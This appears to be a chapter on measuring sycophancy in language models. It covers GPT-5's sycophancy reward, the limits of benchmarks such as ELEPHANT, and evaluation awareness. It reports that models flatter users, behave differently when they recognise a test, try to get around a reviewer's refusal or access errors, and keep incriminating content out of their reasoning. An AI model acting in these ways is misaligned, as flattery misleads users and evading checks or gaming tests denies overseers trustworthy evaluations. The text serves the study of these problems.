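By August 2025, OpenAI was training directly against a sycophancy score. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's safety tests, OpenAI scored the model's replies in conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward signal. The section on sycophancy gives neither a weight for the signal nor a threshold, so the method looks closer to a fixed penalty than to a constraint.

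OpenAI then compared GPT-5 with the most recent version of GPT-4o, not the withdrawn one. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad reply. The live measurement used a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. In the table, gpt-5-main is the fast model that answers most questions, and gpt-5-thinking is the slower reasoning model.

| Model | Offline score | Offline change from GPT-4o | Live change from GPT-4o |
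|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | | |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −64% | −69% (free users), −75% (paid users) |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | −72% | Not reported |

The live rate fell slightly more than the offline score. If gpt-5-main had only learned to do well on test prompts, we would expect the live rate to have fallen less. This is encouraging evidence that reducing sycophancy on a trained measure can also reduce it with real users. However, OpenAI chose both the training conversations and the test messages to resemble live traffic, so the result only covers a case where training, testing and real use were fairly similar.

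The live figures are preliminary, and the card gives only relative changes, not the underlying rates. A fall of 69% could mean a drop from 4% to about 1.2%, or from 0.4% to about 0.12%. Even the lower rate would matter at ChatGPT's scale. In April 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each received one reply a week, a rate of 0.12% would mean 600,000 sycophantic replies a week.

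It is also unclear whether the same detector produced the training reward, the offline scores and the live rates. If it did, all three would miss the same kinds of sycophancy. Suppose 10% of GPT-4o's live replies were sycophantic and the detector caught 90% of those, for a measured rate of 9%, while for GPT-5 it caught sycophancy in 2.8% of replies and missed it in another 4%. The measured rate would have fallen by 69%, but the true rate only from 10% to 6.8%, or by 32%. For factual errors, OpenAI had people check its automatic grader and found 75% agreement, but it reports no such check in the section on sycophancy.

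Because the A/B test compared the two models on traffic from the same period, a change in what people asked is unlikely to explain the fall. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the test can't isolate the effect of the sycophancy reward. That would take a second GPT-5 trained the same way without the reward, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

The card does describe one training method, "safe-completions", in terms of constraints. The method aims to make replies as helpful as possible within the limits of OpenAI's safety policy. It applies to requests for dangerous or otherwise disallowed material, and its description includes no multiplier or numerical limit. No developer seems to have reported training a released model subject to a threshold on sycophancy.

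### Newer system cards

In its system card for GPT-5.5, a later model, OpenAI notes that the results in its system cards come from offline evaluations, which use fixed tests, unless it states otherwise. The live comparison for GPT-5 is therefore more informative than another offline score would be.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related problem, emotional reliance, with a more demanding method. Simulated users hold long conversations with the model and adapt to its replies, and OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model can discourage dependence on chatbots and still endorse a user's false belief, so the result can't be used as a sycophancy score. OpenAI also made the conversations deliberately difficult and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

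The Astra card also reports two tests of whether the model respects restrictions, which OpenAI kept separate from training by building them afterward. In the first, an automatic reviewer had just refused to let the model run a command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the second, the model met obstacles such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. A developer who had run only the first test might have concluded that Astra always respects restrictions. A sycophancy score of zero on a single test would deserve the same caution, even if the developer had kept the test out of training.

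Anthropic also measures sycophancy in its Claude models. In June 2026, it reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. The name suggests needless discouragement, which a limit on sycophancy alone would not prevent. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported broadly similar results to Opus 5 on tests of user wellbeing, and slightly more even-handed answers to political prompts. These subjects overlap with sycophancy, but a model can treat political views even-handedly on average and still lean towards whichever view the user expresses.

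We can't use such statements to rank the two companies' models. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found no single broad safety test that developers consistently apply to all leading models. Ulurmak and Kurban accept a system card as good evidence of what a developer says it tested, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. A developer also chooses its own prompts, detector and comparison model, and can leave any unflattering choice out of a card without making the published numbers false.

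### Whether different tests rank models alike

Independent researchers can give several models the same test, which avoids part of this problem, but they still have to choose a definition of sycophancy. Tests of factual capitulation, such as the rebuttal test, use questions with correct answers. The ELEPHANT benchmark measures social sycophancy, where there may be no correct answer.

ELEPHANT draws on open-ended requests for advice, statements that contain a doubtful assumption, and posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It uses only posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. The benchmark separately scores several behaviours, including validation (offering emotional support for the user's position), indirectness (avoiding a clear recommendation) and framing (accepting the assumptions in the user's account).

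We can use the scores from Yang and colleagues given earlier to rank three open models from least to most sycophantic on both kinds of test and on the opinion test.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal (factual) | Tülu 3, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 | SmolLM3, Tülu 3, OLMo 3 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3, Tülu 3, SmolLM3 | SmolLM3, then OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 tied |
| Social (ELEPHANT) | Tülu 3, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 | Tülu 3, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 |

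After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 is the most sycophantic model on the factual and social tests but the least sycophantic on the opinion test. Rankings of the final versions are more consistent across tests, with OLMo 3 last or tied for last on every one. Some of this consistency means little, because the final opinion scores all lie between 91.7% and 93.5%, too close to distinguish the models well, and SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 differ by only half a point on the social test.

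The results from these three small open models show that one sycophancy score can't safely be used in place of the others. A developer who picked the fine-tuned checkpoint with the lowest opinion score would have picked the one with the highest factual and social scores. Three models are too few to establish how closely scores under the different definitions correlate, and these results don't show how the leading commercial models rank.

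Averaging ELEPHANT's measures can also hide differences between them. Supervised fine-tuning sharply increased validation and indirectness in Yang and colleagues' models, but acceptance of the user's framing started high and changed little in most of them. Suppose a model scores 80% on validation, 80% on indirectness and 90% on framing, for an average of 83%. If training reduces the first two to 50% and leaves framing alone, the average falls to 63%. The model would then meet a 65% limit while still accepting nine out of ten doubtful assumptions. Similarly, validation and indirectness improved in Mohsin and colleagues' training experiments, but framing did not.

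Two papers can also use the same prompts but measure different things. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects sycophancy, uses ELEPHANT's prompts but labels each reply only as sycophantic or not. For the statements with doubtful assumptions, the model must answer "agree" or "disagree", and every "agree" counts as sycophantic. This simplifies scoring but rules out a reply that accepts part of the statement and corrects the rest. For requests for advice, a judge model decides whether the reply endorses the user's framing or offers a more independent assessment. A reply that comforts the user and then challenges the framing could therefore count as validation in ELEPHANT but as not sycophantic in *SyPS*.

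A threshold of, say, 20% "on ELEPHANT" is therefore incomplete unless the developer also names the behaviour, the prompts and the scoring rule.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. The detector could then be right about every reply in the test, and the results could still be misleading about how the model ordinarily behaves.

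A short calculation gives the size of the possible error. Let q be the share of test prompts that the model recognises as a test. In the worst case, it is never sycophantic on those prompts, so all of its measured sycophancy comes from the rest. If the measured rate is at most d, the rate on unrecognised prompts can be as high as

d / (1 − q)

This is also the highest possible rate in use if the model never suspects that real use is a test and the test prompts it fails to recognise otherwise resemble real ones. With a threshold of 5%, the limit in use is 5.8% if the model recognises 14% of test prompts, 8.8% if it recognises 43%, and 50% if it recognises 90%. The guarantee therefore weakens only slightly if the model occasionally recognises tests, but it becomes almost worthless if the model recognises nearly all of them.

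The two lower percentages come from real models, though not from sycophancy tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-5. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Apollo could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in such tests than in use.

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests, a judge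 found that in 43% of the transcripts, awareness of the test had probably influenced a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

The second figure comes from a post on the forum LessWrong by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post criticises Anthropic for being unclear about how common the awareness is and for saying little about how it changes the model's behaviour. The second criticism matters more for a threshold, because awareness could either lower or raise measured sycophancy. A model that recognises a planted error may take more care to correct it, whereas one that takes the conversation for fiction may play along with the user. The formula above covers only the first case. In the second, the test would overstate sycophancy in use.

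Comparing replies with and without signs of test awareness is not enough to measure how awareness affects behaviour. Apollo found that GPT-5 acted deceptively less often in samples where it mentioned the test, but the pattern came from differences between test environments. Within single environments, there was no consistent relationship. In a hypothetical example, a model recognises the test in 30% of samples from one environment and 5% from another. It deceives in 2% of samples from the first and 10% from the second, whether or not it recognises the test. With 1,000 samples from each, the pooled deception rate is 3.1% when the model recognises the test and 6.6% when it doesn't.

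A sycophancy test that mixes obvious trivia with realistic requests for advice could mislead in the same way. A better experiment would present each request both with and without the usual signs of a test, and compare the replies.

How often a model mentions being tested is also becoming a less reliable measure of how often it recognises a test. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A model that mentions tests less often may therefore have stopped recognising them, or may only have stopped writing about them. Anthropic's examination of internal activity partly avoids this ambiguity, but it depends on how accurately the tools interpret that activity.

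A sycophancy constraint could in principle encourage a model to behave differently in tests. The multiplier depends only on the score on training prompts. If those prompts share a feature that real conversations lack, a model that avoids sycophancy only when it detects that feature will meet the threshold as well as one that avoids it everywhere. This resembles the earlier problem of a change in the prompt population, except that the developer may not notice the feature the model has learned to use. None of the published experiments on sycophancy training described so far tested for this.

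Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real use. For Astra, OpenAI simulated deployment on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and warned that its employees' work differs from that of outside customers. A sycophancy test could start from real users' messages, with their permission, and have the new model write the next reply.

Measuring sycophancy in live traffic goes further, because there is no artificial test for the model to recognise. GPT-5's sycophancy fell more in live traffic than offline, which gives some reassurance that the model did not improve only in tests. However, the live figure is for gpt-5-main, and OpenAI reports none for gpt-5-thinking. Developers can collect live data before a full release. OpenAI could have done so in the A/B test it ran before the GPT-4o update, by scoring replies for sycophancy as well as asking whether users liked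 them.
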